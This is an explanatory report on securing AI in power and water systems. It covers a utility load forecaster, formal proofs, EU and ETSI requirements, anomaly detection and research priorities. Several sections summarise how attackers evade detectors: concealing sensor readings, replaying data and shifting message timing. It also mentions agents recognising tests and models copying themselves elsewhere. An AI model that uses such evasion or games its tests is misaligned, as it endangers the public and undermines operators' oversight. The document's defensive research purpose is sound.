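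The adaptive test shows that the repair is incomplete, which the utility would have missed if it had only repeated the old attack. On an evening with only 50 MW in reserve, the utility would still be up to 58 MW short, compared with 130 MW before the repair. It could close the gap by holding another 60 MW in reserve on such evenings.

The test of normal performance should cover rare conditions as well as average ones. For example, the retrained forecaster that added 12 MW per degree might look accurate over a mild year but fail in the first heatwave. NIST recommends measuring accuracy and resistance to attack together.

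The operator also needs to confirm that the model it tested is the model in use. If the model runs on its own server, it can compare the fingerprint of the file in use with that of the file it tested. This check is harder for a hosted language model, because the supplier could switch to a cheaper one without the customer knowing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. In tests on a model with 400 billion parameters, checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds, and producing replies with proofs was about 72 times as slow per processor as running the model normally. That is too slow for routine use but might be practical for occasional spot checks.

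### Proofs for software

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs previously took experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes how Claude wrote proofs about open-source libraries from a Google project that tests software by fuzzing. Fuzzing runs a program on enormous numbers of inputs to see whether any make it fail, so it can find errors but cannot try every input. Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into precise mathematical statements of what should never happen, then wrote proofs that it could not happen. A separate program checked the proofs, so nobody had to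 trust Claude's reasoning or read all 180 million lines.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 points at which fuzz tests enter software libraries. The proofs establish that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The programs run one task at a time on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

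The work also revealed errors that years of testing had missed. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, describes one that could make a decompression program write outside its allotted memory, and another, in an image decoder, that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes. Claude corrected errors that it found and proved the new versions correct.

This is a major advance for flaws like the pump controller's buffer overflow. A supplier could use the same method to rule them out in the code that reads a weather feed or loads a model. Critical infrastructure depends on a lot of ordinary code, so the benefit could be large.

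The proofs still depend on their assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes stating the right property and modelling the system correctly. They work for a verification company, but an independent case supports their argument. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes testing a compression program verified in the proof language Lean and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program runs on. According to the results quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code, and both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered.

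Proving that the code is correct does not show that the model is sound. With flaw B, the forecasting program reads the false temperatures, performs every calculation correctly and exits normally, as a proof of its code would guarantee. The fault lies in the relationship that the model learned and in the data it received.

To prove something useful about the forecast, a developer would need to define a good forecast precisely. Nobody can prove that the forecast will match tomorrow's demand, because demand depends partly on what customers do. A developer could instead prove that small changes in temperature cannot change the forecast much, as described above, or that the scheduling software always keeps a minimum reserve whatever the forecast is. The reserve proof may be more useful because it would hold even if an attacker replaced the whole forecasting model.

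### What the EU and ETSI require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can be achieved through measures such as backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that tamper with training data or pre-trained components, or that use altered inputs. The article does not name prompt injection, but it probably counts as an altered input.

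The article sets no numerical standard, so a provider and a regulator could disagree over whether a 108 MW error is appropriate for a large utility. The proposed delay for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for infrastructure uses, would also apply to this article. Buyers should check the date in the final text and whether their system counts as high-risk.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) gives more practical detail in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, one of the documents that CISA and its partners list for operators. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and issued a version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal.

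The principle on updates is the most relevant to repairs. Developers have to provide security updates where possible and have plans to limit the risk where they cannot. ETSI also wants them to treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. This rule makes sense for the retrained load forecaster, and a buyer can write it into a contract now, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable. But ETSI does not say how much error a particular grid can tolerate, so the buyer has to supply that number.

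## Detecting attacks in operation, and attacks on the detectors

The repaired load forecaster still accepts the data if an attacker lowers every temperature by just under 0.3 degrees, so the utility also needs a way to detect attacks as they happen. Staff can monitor the model's inputs and outputs and run an anomaly detector, a program that flags readings unlike those from normal operation. Many of these detectors are also learned models, so attackers can try to fool them too.

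### What to log

CISA and its partners advise operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, with timestamps. For the load forecaster, the utility should keep the temperatures as they arrived, before any program fills gaps or corrects errors. It should also keep the model's fingerprint, the forecast, the resulting schedule and the demand that followed. Without the original temperatures, an investigator can't tell whether the model received false data or mishandled accurate data. For a language-model agent, the equivalent record is the text it read, the tools it called and the account it used.

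The logs belong on a separate server that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the forecasting server could delete the evidence. The utility also has to keep the logs for a long time, because poisoned training data may do no visible harm until the next heatwave.

### Setting safe bounds

Some bounds come from physics or equipment limits, such as the height of a tank. Others come from past performance. In an example from CISA and its partners, a simple statistical program flags a maintenance model's predictions of equipment downtime when they are far outside the usual range.

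Suppose the error in the utility's evening forecast averages zero, with a standard deviation of 40 MW. A common choice is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations, or 120 MW. The attack that gets past the utility's weather check makes the forecast 108 MW too low. Ordinary errors would push the total past 120 MW and trigger the alarm on only about 38% of days.

Averaging the error over four days works better against a persistent attack. If the daily errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 40 ÷ √4 = 20 MW, so the limit falls to 60 MW. If the same attack continued for four days, the average error would exceed that limit about 99% of the time.

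Neither limit can stop an attack confined to a single evening, because the utility learns the error only after the peak. So it also needs limits it can check before the peak, such as a limit on the difference between the two weather feeds.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary fault

A reading outside its bounds often has a cause other than an attack. Conditions may have gradually moved away from those in the training data (data drift), a sensor may have failed, or the process itself may have changed.

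| Cause | Typical pattern | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| False weather data | One feed departs from the other, and the forecast errs in one direction | Ask the weather company for its original values; look for unusual logins |
| Drift | Errors grow over weeks while the feeds agree | Test the model on recent data |
| Sensor failure | One reading freezes, jumps or disappears | Compare nearby sensors; send someone to look |
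| Changed process | Errors start on a date that matches a known event, such as a factory opening | Ask planners and control-room staff |

An attacker can imitate any of the innocent patterns. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that physical measurements alone cannot reliably separate faults from attacks on solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. Industry analysts combine the measurements with computer logs by hand, which is slow. Ahsan and colleagues partly automate this work by tracing how a measurement passes through the control software, but they have tested the method on only five cases.

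*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead places one detector beside the controller and another beside the plant. Faults and falsified signals affect the two detectors differently. The evidence for this design comes from simulation.

Drift in normal readings can cause frequent false alarms. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, set alarm thresholds that only 1% of normal training data exceeded. On later data from a water-treatment testbed, four of the five detectors they tested flagged 78% to 80% of the normal readings.

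The obvious remedy is to update the detector's record of what is normal, but a long attack can then become part of that record. Shi and colleagues tested updates on 15 combinations of detector and dataset, measuring the chance that a detector scores a moment under attack as more suspicious than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After updating, this chance fell from 0.887 to 0.518 for one detector and rose from 0.458 to 0.774 for another.

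Updating only where errors had stayed high gave a better average (0.809) than always updating (0.759) or never updating (0.751). But this rule used the whole recording, which a live operator would not have, and it worked poorly on a different kind of industrial process.

An attacker might also exploit updates by changing readings a little at a time. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested this on the same water testbed, and the detector resisted most of the attacks. For three of the attacks, adding two related sensors to the model prevented the poisoning completely. It still seems sensible to have a person approve each update and to keep the previous version of the detector for comparison.

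### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector judges the system once a minute and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the detector raises about 526 false alarms. If one 60-minute attack occurs during the year and the detector flags 95% of its minutes, the share of alarms that are real is

57 ÷ (57 + 526) ≈ 0.10.

Only about one alarm in ten is real, even though the detector is right 99.9% of the time on normal data. If an attack occurs once in ten years, the share of alarms that are real falls to about 1%. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events.

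Control-room staff would see an even worse ratio, because the 57 real alarms all belong to one event. The utility could require two flagged minutes in a row before raising an alarm. If false flags were independent, this would leave about one false alarm every two years (525,600 × 0.001² ≈ 0.5 a year). But they usually come in runs, because whatever caused the first is still there a minute later.

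Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) ran a detector on a working water testbed and averaged its results over five minutes (*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*). It still produced two false alarms, each lasting ten minutes, in seven hours without attacks. At that rate, it would produce about 2,500 a year, although seven hours is too short for a good estimate.

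Few studies fix the false-alarm rate before measuring detection. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) fixed it at 0.1% for 11 detectors. For a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, this is about three false alarms a day. Blakely added artificial disturbances to recorded data from a real sodium test loop and from a simulated chemical plant.

On the simulator, the better of the two neural detectors flagged at least 89% of the affected readings for two of the seven disturbances. On the real plant, neither flagged more than 12% for any of the nine disturbances. At least one of the four older statistical methods flagged essentially every affected reading for seven of the nine disturbances on the plant. For an artificial oscillation in flow, however, their best result fell from 100% on the simulator to 6% on the plant.

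The two plants run different processes, so the gap may not be due to simulation alone. The disturbances also did not change in response to the detectors. Even so, a buyer has good reason to try a simple statistical detector first and to test any detector on the plant's own data.

### When to fall back before investigating

Finding the cause of an alarm may take hours, and the evening peak may come sooner. The utility should switch to its fallback before finding the cause if waiting would cost more on average than switching. Suppose an evening without the model costs $20,000 in extra reserve, and a shortage costs $20 million. Switching is then worthwhile if the alarm raises the chance of a shortage by more than 0.1 percentage points.

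With 300 MW in reserve, the utility could absorb the 108 MW attack, so staff can investigate while the model keeps running. They should switch at once if the reserve is only 50 MW, even though the alarm is probably false. Switching at every alarm would be too expensive, because with 526 independent false alarms a year, there would be at least one on about three days in four.

Staff can almost always start by withdrawing an agent's permission to change records, because this causes little disruption. But disconnecting a model that is controlling a pump could itself be dangerous, so engineers need to decide in advance which state is safe and how to reach it.

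### How a detector learns what is normal

Erba and colleagues studied reconstruction-based detectors. The developer trains a neural network on normal readings until it can reproduce them accurately from a compressed or otherwise constrained internal form. The network learns which readings normally occur together, so it reproduces unusual combinations badly. For *n* sensors, the detector calculates

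error = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) ÷ *n*

where each *d* is the difference between a sensor's reading and the network's version of it. The detector raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold, for example one that only 0.5% of the training data exceeded.

Two flow meters on the same pipe normally agree, so a very simple detector might reconstruct both readings as their average and raise an alarm when the mean squared error exceeds 4. If a leak makes the meters read 100 and 90 litres per second, the reconstruction is 95 and 95, the error is (5² + 5²) ÷ 2 = 25, and the detector raises an alarm. If an attacker makes the second meter report 97, the error falls to 2.25 and the detector raises no alarm. A third meter that the attacker doesn't control could reveal the leak.

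A detector can also miss a whole type of change. One that checks only the differences between consecutive hours would miss an attack that lowers all 24 temperatures equally, because the differences stay the same. Blakely found that a detector based on rates of change did no better than chance against a constant offset on the plant, and that it rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one. Detectors that compared levels caught the frozen sensor easily, so an operator should combine detectors that measure different things.

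Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, provide a way to search for such blind spots. In its simplest form, their measure is

Γ = the smallest ‖*Jb*‖ over all changes *b* with *u* · *b* = 1

Here *b* is a small change to the inputs an attacker controls, *J* describes how the detector responds to it, and *u* describes how the model's prediction responds. A low Γ means the attacker can do a lot of harm while the detector barely responds. For the equal temperature shift, Γ is zero.

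On a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors, one detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single sensor. But for 64.7% of the combinations of sensors and predictions that Chebolu and colleagues examined, it could not detect some harmful change, at least to a first approximation. Checking combinations in order of Γ found a median of four confirmed failures in ten checks, compared with none in random order. Ranking them by how strongly the prediction responds to each set of sensors is simpler and also found four, so an operator could start with that.

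### Hiding attacks on water systems

In experiments by Erba and colleagues, an attacker who has already disturbed the physical process alters sensor readings to hide the disturbance. The researchers measured recall, the share of attacked moments that the detector flags. A white-box attacker who could alter the readings of 4 of the 82 sensors in a water distribution testbed reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

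The black-box attacker knew only that the operator used this general type of detector. The attacker trained a separate network on recorded normal readings and used it to make abnormal readings look normal. When the attacker controlled all 82 sensors, the detector's recall fell to 0.31. In a live trial on the testbed, the detector caught four of five physical disturbances. It caught none of them when either attacker, again controlling every sensor, hid them.

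The simplest way to hide an attack is to replay old readings. In a simulated water network, this worked only if the attacker controlled at least 40 of 43 sensors, because otherwise the remaining live readings contradicted the replayed ones. Blakely's detectors, by contrast, missed replayed readings entirely, probably because the plant was running normally and the replay hid nothing that would have shown up on other sensors.

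*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) uses recorded data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore. The paper's detector predicts the next readings from earlier ones and raises an alarm if the accumulated difference between predicted and actual readings grows too large.

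Zizzo and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the detector completely and has an accurate model of how the plant will behave, but cannot predict random sensor noise. When the detector monitored 12 sensors, it caught 24 of 34 recorded attacks, and the researchers hid 23 of those 24 by altering an average of 2.87 sensors. When the detector monitored 26 sensors and other devices, they hid 27 of 29 by altering an average of 3.74.

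These attacks depended partly on knowing the exact detector. When Zizzo and colleagues retrained the detector with the same design and data, 18 of the 23 hidden attacks still worked in the first case and 15 of the 27 in the second. Monitoring more of the plant also made attacks harder.

Another defence follows from an earlier study they describe, in which the attacker could not send different readings to the detector and the controller. The same false reading therefore had to both fool the detector and cause the intended physical damage. The researchers found no effective attack, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. An operator should therefore try to feed the detector and the controller from the same protected source.

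### Changing only the timing of messages

An attacker may not need to alter any readings. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) attacked intrusion detectors, which look for malicious network traffic. These detectors group messages into short windows, here two seconds long, and calculate features such as the number of messages and the average gap between them. Moving a message from one window to the next changes the features of both.

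The attacker controls a device on the network and changes only the timing of that device's messages. This attack needs no knowledge of the model and no test queries. Another attack, which searched by querying one of the detectors, hid more of the backdoor traffic but took 29,120 queries, which a defender could notice.

Ennaji and colleagues tested 14 categories of malicious traffic from two datasets against three types of classifier. With shifts of up to one second, the results varied enormously:

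| Traffic | Previously detected windows that escaped |
|---|---|
| Scanning and password attacks (first dataset) | About 1% or less |
| Ransomware (first dataset) | 41% with a neural network; about 6% with two tree-based classifiers |
| Slow attacks that exhaust a server's connections (second dataset) | 79% to 96% |

Part of the success against slow attacks came from windows that the attacker had emptied, which left the detector with nothing to classify.

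They also tested four defences, which checked the gaps between messages, the consistency of the windows, the order of messages and any drift from expected timing. With shifts of up to 0.1 seconds, 83.6% of the altered traffic evaded all four, compared with 34.0% for shifts of up to one second. The drift check made almost all the detections. The gap check was bound to do badly because the attack stays within the natural variation that the check allows.

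Larger shifts hide more traffic but are easier to detect, so a drift check is a reasonable addition to an intrusion detector. However, these figures come from backdoor traffic, and at most 23% of its windows escaped the classifiers. They don't show how well the checks would work against the slow attacks that escaped most often.

### The same few testbeds

Many of these results come from related sources. *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (2023) reviewed 609 papers that proposed detectors. Only a third used any public dataset, and 20.4% of all 609 used SWaT or a dataset from a miniature gas pipeline. The centre in Singapore that built SWaT also produced both datasets that Erba and colleagues used in their experiments.

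Recent work still depends on the same data. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) used SWaT and its companion water distribution testbed, WADI. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) notes that WADI can receive treated water from SWaT, so the two testbeds are not physically separate.

SWaT's main recording covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, none of them repeated. The attackers usually made no effort to hide, according to *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019). A high score on SWaT is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a careful intruder elsewhere. In *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), one method scored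 0.832 on SWaT but 0.615 on WADI, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms.

Studies of different detectors and different kinds of attacker access all found ways to evade detection, so it is better established that detectors are vulnerable than how vulnerable they are. None of these studies attacked a detector at a working utility.

### What to do after an alarm

CISA and its partners tell operators to add attacks on AI and AI failures to their incident plans, but leave the detailed steps to each operator. For the load forecaster, the steps might be:

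1. Preserve the original inputs, the forecast, the logs and the exact version of the model before anyone restarts or retrains it. If the evening peak is close, staff switch to the fallback first and rely on the automatic logs.
2. Isolate the model by stopping its forecasts from reaching the scheduling software. Staff also block the suspect feed and suspend any account that may have altered it.
3. Run the schedule manually, using the fallback that staff have practised, and confirm that it does not use the suspect feed.
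4. Reproduce the forecast by giving the saved inputs to a saved copy of the model. If the copy produces a different forecast, someone may have changed the live model or its output. If it produces the same one, staff replace the suspect temperatures with those from the second weather company. A normal forecast then points to the feed, while another bad one points to a different input or to the model itself.
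5. Notify the weather company, the supplier and the government response team, and check whether a legal reporting deadline has started.
6. Return the model to service only on conditions that the utility wrote down before the incident.

Those conditions could require staff to have found the cause or to have a safeguard against every plausible cause. In tests on a copy of the model, neither the old attack nor an adaptive version of it should cause a shortage. The live model's fingerprint should match that of the tested copy, and the live model should run for a week with its forecasts logged but not used. A named manager then approves its return to service. If the investigation never finds a cause, the utility may still need the model back, but the utility should then hold extra reserve.

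### Why there are so few confirmed incidents

A short list of confirmed attacks may mean that attacks are rare or that operators don't recognise them. An attack joins the list only if someone notices the disturbance, identifies it as deliberate and reports it. If there are 100 attacks, and operators notice 30%, identify 20% of those as deliberate and report 20% of the ones they identify, the list will contain about one attack (100 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.2). Two attacks would produce almost the same list if those rates were 80%, 90% and 80% (2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 1.2).

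There is reason to doubt that the real rates are high, because intruders may prefer theft or ransom, which are easier and more profitable. Detection is poor, but that is not evidence that hidden attacks exist. Ahsan and colleagues warn that operators can mistake attacks for faults. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) reports that few plants use specialised industrial detectors, and suggests that this may be partly because the detectors need extensive training data and are difficult to tune.

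Operators can measure part of the problem by asking staff in their planted-error exercises to also judge whether each error is deliberate. If staff identify 5 of 20 false temperature forecasts as deliberate, the identification rate is 25%. In the earlier calculation, 150 years of operation without a successful attack would be fairly strong evidence against a yearly probability of 2%, assuming that utilities noticed every attack. At a 25% identification rate, equally strong evidence would require about 600 years of operation without an identified attack.

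## Choosing the protective research

A utility that lists, tests, repairs and monitors its load forecaster still has to guess how often anyone attacks such models, and whether an attack that works in simulation would also work in its own control room. Protective research, which mainly produces better knowledge of such attacks or better defences against them, could replace some of these guesses. Funders cannot pay for every study, so it helps to start with a decision that operators cannot make well and work out which measurement would settle it.

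For example, the second weather feed would halve the expected loss from a false temperature forecast. It would cover its yearly cost if the yearly probability of the attack were above 0.5% (0.5 × 0.005 × $20 million = $50,000), but the utility's estimate runs from 0.05% to 2%. A study that narrowed the range to between 1% and 2% would show that the feed is worth its cost. If the study instead narrowed it to between 0.3% and 1%, the utility still would not know whether to buy the feed, because that range includes 0.5%. Funders should therefore ask applicants which results would change an operator's decision.

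The gaps in current practice suggest six directions for research.

### Deployment and incident data

Within months, a research team could measure how widely utilities use AI by choosing 100 at random from a regulator's list and helping each complete the same AI inventory. The team's estimate of the share of utilities with a model that acts without a person's approval would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

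Attack rates take much longer to measure. To rule out a 0.5% yearly probability of a successful attack with 95% confidence, utilities would need about 600 years of combined operation without one. If staff identify only a quarter of attacks, they would need about 2,400 years, or eight years at 300 utilities. If no successful attack were identified in that time, utilities would have a good reason to spend the money for the second feed elsewhere.

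The main obstacle to counting attacks is that operators have little reason to report them. The evidence may also be poor. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop noted that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its incident-response guidance and may extend its log-management guidance to cover AI. Attacks could be counted if operators kept common records, but someone would still have to collect those records.

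### Attacks under real plant constraints

Researchers have run most published attacks on grid models in simulation. A research team could test one utility's load forecaster in three settings to find out how well simulated results predict the effect in a working plant. The last setting would be a shadow deployment, in which the model receives live data but controls nothing.

The team first sets the objective that no attack should leave the utility short of generation at the evening peak. It then fixes a list of 100 attacks before seeing any results. The attacks differ in which inputs the attacker can alter, by how much, and how well the attacker knows the model. For comparison, the team adds some random changes to the inputs of the same size.

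| Setting | What is real | What it adds | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The model and cleaned records of past evenings | A cheap first estimate for every attack | All 100 attacks on a year of past evenings |
| Hardware in the loop | The forecasting server, its input checks, controllers and protective relays | Delays, rejected inputs and equipment that trips | 30 attacks on four evenings each |
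| Shadow deployment | Live weather, demand and reserves | Missing data, unusual days and ordinary forecasting errors | All 100 attacks every evening for a year |

The team should build the simulation the way published experiments do, because it wants to check that method. Hardware tests run in real time, so testing 120 four-hour evenings at two a day takes 60 working days. For the hardware tests, the team randomly picks 15 attacks that the simulation predicts will cause a shortage and 15 from the rest. The second group is needed to find attacks that cause a shortage although the simulation predicted none.

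In the shadow deployment, a one-way link sends a copy of the utility's live inputs to a separate server. One copy of the forecaster receives the true inputs, and 100 others each receive inputs altered by one attack. Every copy sees the same evening, so the differences between their forecasts come from the attacks and not from the weather. All the copies must retrain on the same dates as the live model, or the team will end up comparing different models. For each copy, the team calculates

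shortage = max(0, *D* − *F* − *r*)

where *D* is the actual demand, *F* is the forecast and *r* is the reserve that the utility held. An attack is harmful on a given evening if its copy shows a shortage and the copy with true inputs does not.

Suppose the forecast from true inputs is 4,000 MW, an attack lowers it to 3,892 MW, and the reserve is 120 MW. If demand is exactly 4,000 MW, the reserve covers the 108 MW error. But if demand is 4,030 MW, which is within the forecaster's ordinary error, the utility is 4,030 − 3,892 − 120 = 18 MW short. In a simulation that assumes an accurate forecaster, as Chao and colleagues' did, this attack would appear harmless.

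The team then compares the settings. Suppose the simulation predicts that 40 of the 100 attacks will cause a shortage. In the shadow deployment, 18 of those 40 do so on at least one evening, as do 3 of the other 60. The simulation then overestimates the danger, since fewer than half of the attacks it flagged caused a shortage. It still works fairly well as a filter, because only 5% of the attacks it did not flag caused one. But with only 60 attacks in that group, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, even if the list of attacks is typical of what attackers would try.

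Some of the disagreement could come from different weather in the two years. To check this, the team reruns the simulation on the records from the shadow year. Any remaining disagreement comes from something the simulation left out, which the hardware tests may identify.

If several utilities with different forecasters got similar results, small utilities could screen attacks in a shared testbed and reserve more expensive tests for the few that looked dangerous. If many attacks that looked harmless in the simulation proved harmful, operators should require a shadow test before they connect any forecast to scheduling software.

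A shadow deployment cannot show whether staff would notice a false forecast, so the team would have to test that separately with planted-error exercises. A mild year would also produce few dangerous evenings. The biggest obstacle is access, because the utility would have to share its demand and reserve levels for a year, which an attacker would also want.

*AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda from DARPA, the US defence research agency, includes a similar challenge for AI agents, called predictive evaluation. It warns that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict real-world performance, and that capable agents can learn to recognise a test. A load forecaster cannot recognise a test, so it is an easier place to start.

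### Defences against adaptive attackers

Because a single success rate soon becomes outdated, researchers should measure how much effort it takes to beat a defence and how quickly this falls. An independent team could receive full details of a defence and attack it with limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. Every six months, the team would repeat the test on the unchanged defence with the newest attack tools.

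Suppose 1,000 attempts beat a defence in 5% of scenarios in January and 30% in July. The increase would matter to operators even if the January figure looked excellent. A software company could update the defence in August, but a power station that can change its controllers only at a yearly shutdown could not, so it should rely on limiting what the model can do instead.

No series of tests can show that the next attacker will fail. NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Funders should expect to pay for repeated tests rather than a single conclusive one.

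### Severity measured by physical consequence

The CVSS base scores for flaw B, the forecaster's evasion weakness, did not account for the utility's reserves. A physical measure could instead use megawatts of unmet demand. Suppose the utility holds 300 MW in reserve on 90% of evenings, 150 MW on 8% and 50 MW on 2%. The original 180 MW attack would then cause shortages of 0, 30 and 130 MW respectively, an average of 0.08 × 30 + 0.02 × 130 = 5 MW. The average is a fair measure for a random fault, but an attacker who knows the reserves would choose an evening with a 130 MW shortage, so the measure should include both the 5 MW average and the 130 MW worst case.

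To test such a measure, researchers could simulate the physical effects of 40 known weaknesses and give several teams of analysts written descriptions of the weaknesses. Each team would rank them once by CVSS and once by the new measure. Operators would have good reason to switch if, under the new measure, the teams agreed more often and found more of the ten most harmful weaknesses.

A supplier could publish only the size of the forecast error, and each operator would have to work out the shortage itself.

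### Evidence without exposed models or data

Bieringer and colleagues say more research is needed on what an incident report must contain for others to learn from it. A trial could use 20 known weaknesses in AI models owned by utilities that volunteer. The utilities would prepare packages of synthetic data and substitute models, and an outside laboratory would use them to try to reproduce each weakness. A second team would try to recover secrets, such as reserve levels or a large customer's demand, from the same packages.

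If the laboratory reproduced most of the weaknesses and the second team recovered nothing useful, utilities could share such packages routinely. But the two goals conflict because a substitute that behaves more like the original also tends to reveal more about it.

Alternatively, the laboratory could send its attack program to the data and run it on protected hardware at the utility. Only agreed results, such as the largest forecast error, would leave the site. This avoids the need for a substitute, but the utility has to trust the program and the laboratory has to trust the hardware.

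### Fallback when the AI and its sensors both fail

Most fallback plans assume that staff still have accurate readings once they switch off the model. Researchers could test this assumption on a training simulator. Each crew would work through three simulated evenings in random order: one without the model, one without the model or the weather feed, and one without the model and with several grid sensors giving false but believable readings. The researchers would record how long each crew kept the supply within safe limits and how long the crew took to stop trusting the false sensors.

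If crews typically coped for three hours without a trusted model but the utility needed ten to restore one, the utility would have to buy independent instruments, train more staff or find a faster way to restore the model, because a more robust forecaster would not close that gap.

Trained crews are scarce, and utilities may be reluctant to release them. Drill results would also probably be optimistic, because participants expect something to go wrong and may distrust a sensor sooner than they would on an ordinary night.

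### What the 2025 expert survey ranked

Published research agendas use different methods and mostly have other systems in mind. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only areas they knew, on two scales from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
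- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two averages. Monitoring of language-model agents came fourth, with a score of 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.7. Access control for models had a slightly higher importance rating but came 44th, with a score of 4.75 × 2.75 = 13.06. The method favours work that a modest grant can finish quickly.

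The survey's summary describes eight areas as highly important but not tractable at that scale:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Possible use to a utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | Limits who can query or change a model |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | Shows where a model's components came from |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | Might explain an assistant's bad advice |
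| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | None for a load forecaster |
| Security of model files and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | Makes white-box attacks harder |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | Lets outsiders test a private model |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | Could catch a tampered forecaster |
| Revealing knowledge hidden inside a model | 4.25 | 3.25 | Little direct use |

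"Not tractable" is a little too strong, because a rating of 3 means neutral and only two of the eight areas average below 3. Between three and eight people rated each area, so one different answer could have moved some of these averages noticeably. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional, and suggest larger, multi-year programmes for these areas.

Some of the ratings may already be out of date. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to protect model files against organised criminals and insiders, all designed to be introduced within six to twelve months. This suggests that at least part of the problem is now ordinary engineering work, although listing the controls does not show that they work.

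The survey gives very little guidance on predictive models. Robustness to altered inputs, the research most relevant to flaw B, ranked 65th of the 76 areas with enough ratings. Control theory, which includes keeping AI stable in physical environments, ranked 72nd. The ranking leaves out all four areas on systems other than language models, including attacks on vision and perception, because too few people rated them. The survey's description of one area mentions energy grids and finance as examples.

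The definition of importance contributes to this. A $20 million blackout is far below the $10 billion threshold, and even a hundred of them would cost only $2 billion. A funder concerned about civilisation-wide harm might accept that threshold, but a regulator responsible for maintaining the power supply should not use the ranking to justify delaying evasion research.

### What AI Forge wants answered

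DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's AI centre. They set its challenges using the US government's AI Action Plan and a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA plans to update the document every six months. Five of the challenges concern deliberate attacks:

1. How can a system withstand poisoning and hidden backdoors when nobody can check all of its training data?
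2. Which defences still work against AI-assisted attackers who probe a system continuously and learn from the results?
3. How can a group of agents keep working safely if an attacker controls some of them?
4. How can a system learn from live data without letting an attacker corrupt it?
5. Which measurements of robustness are credible enough to support certification and deployment?

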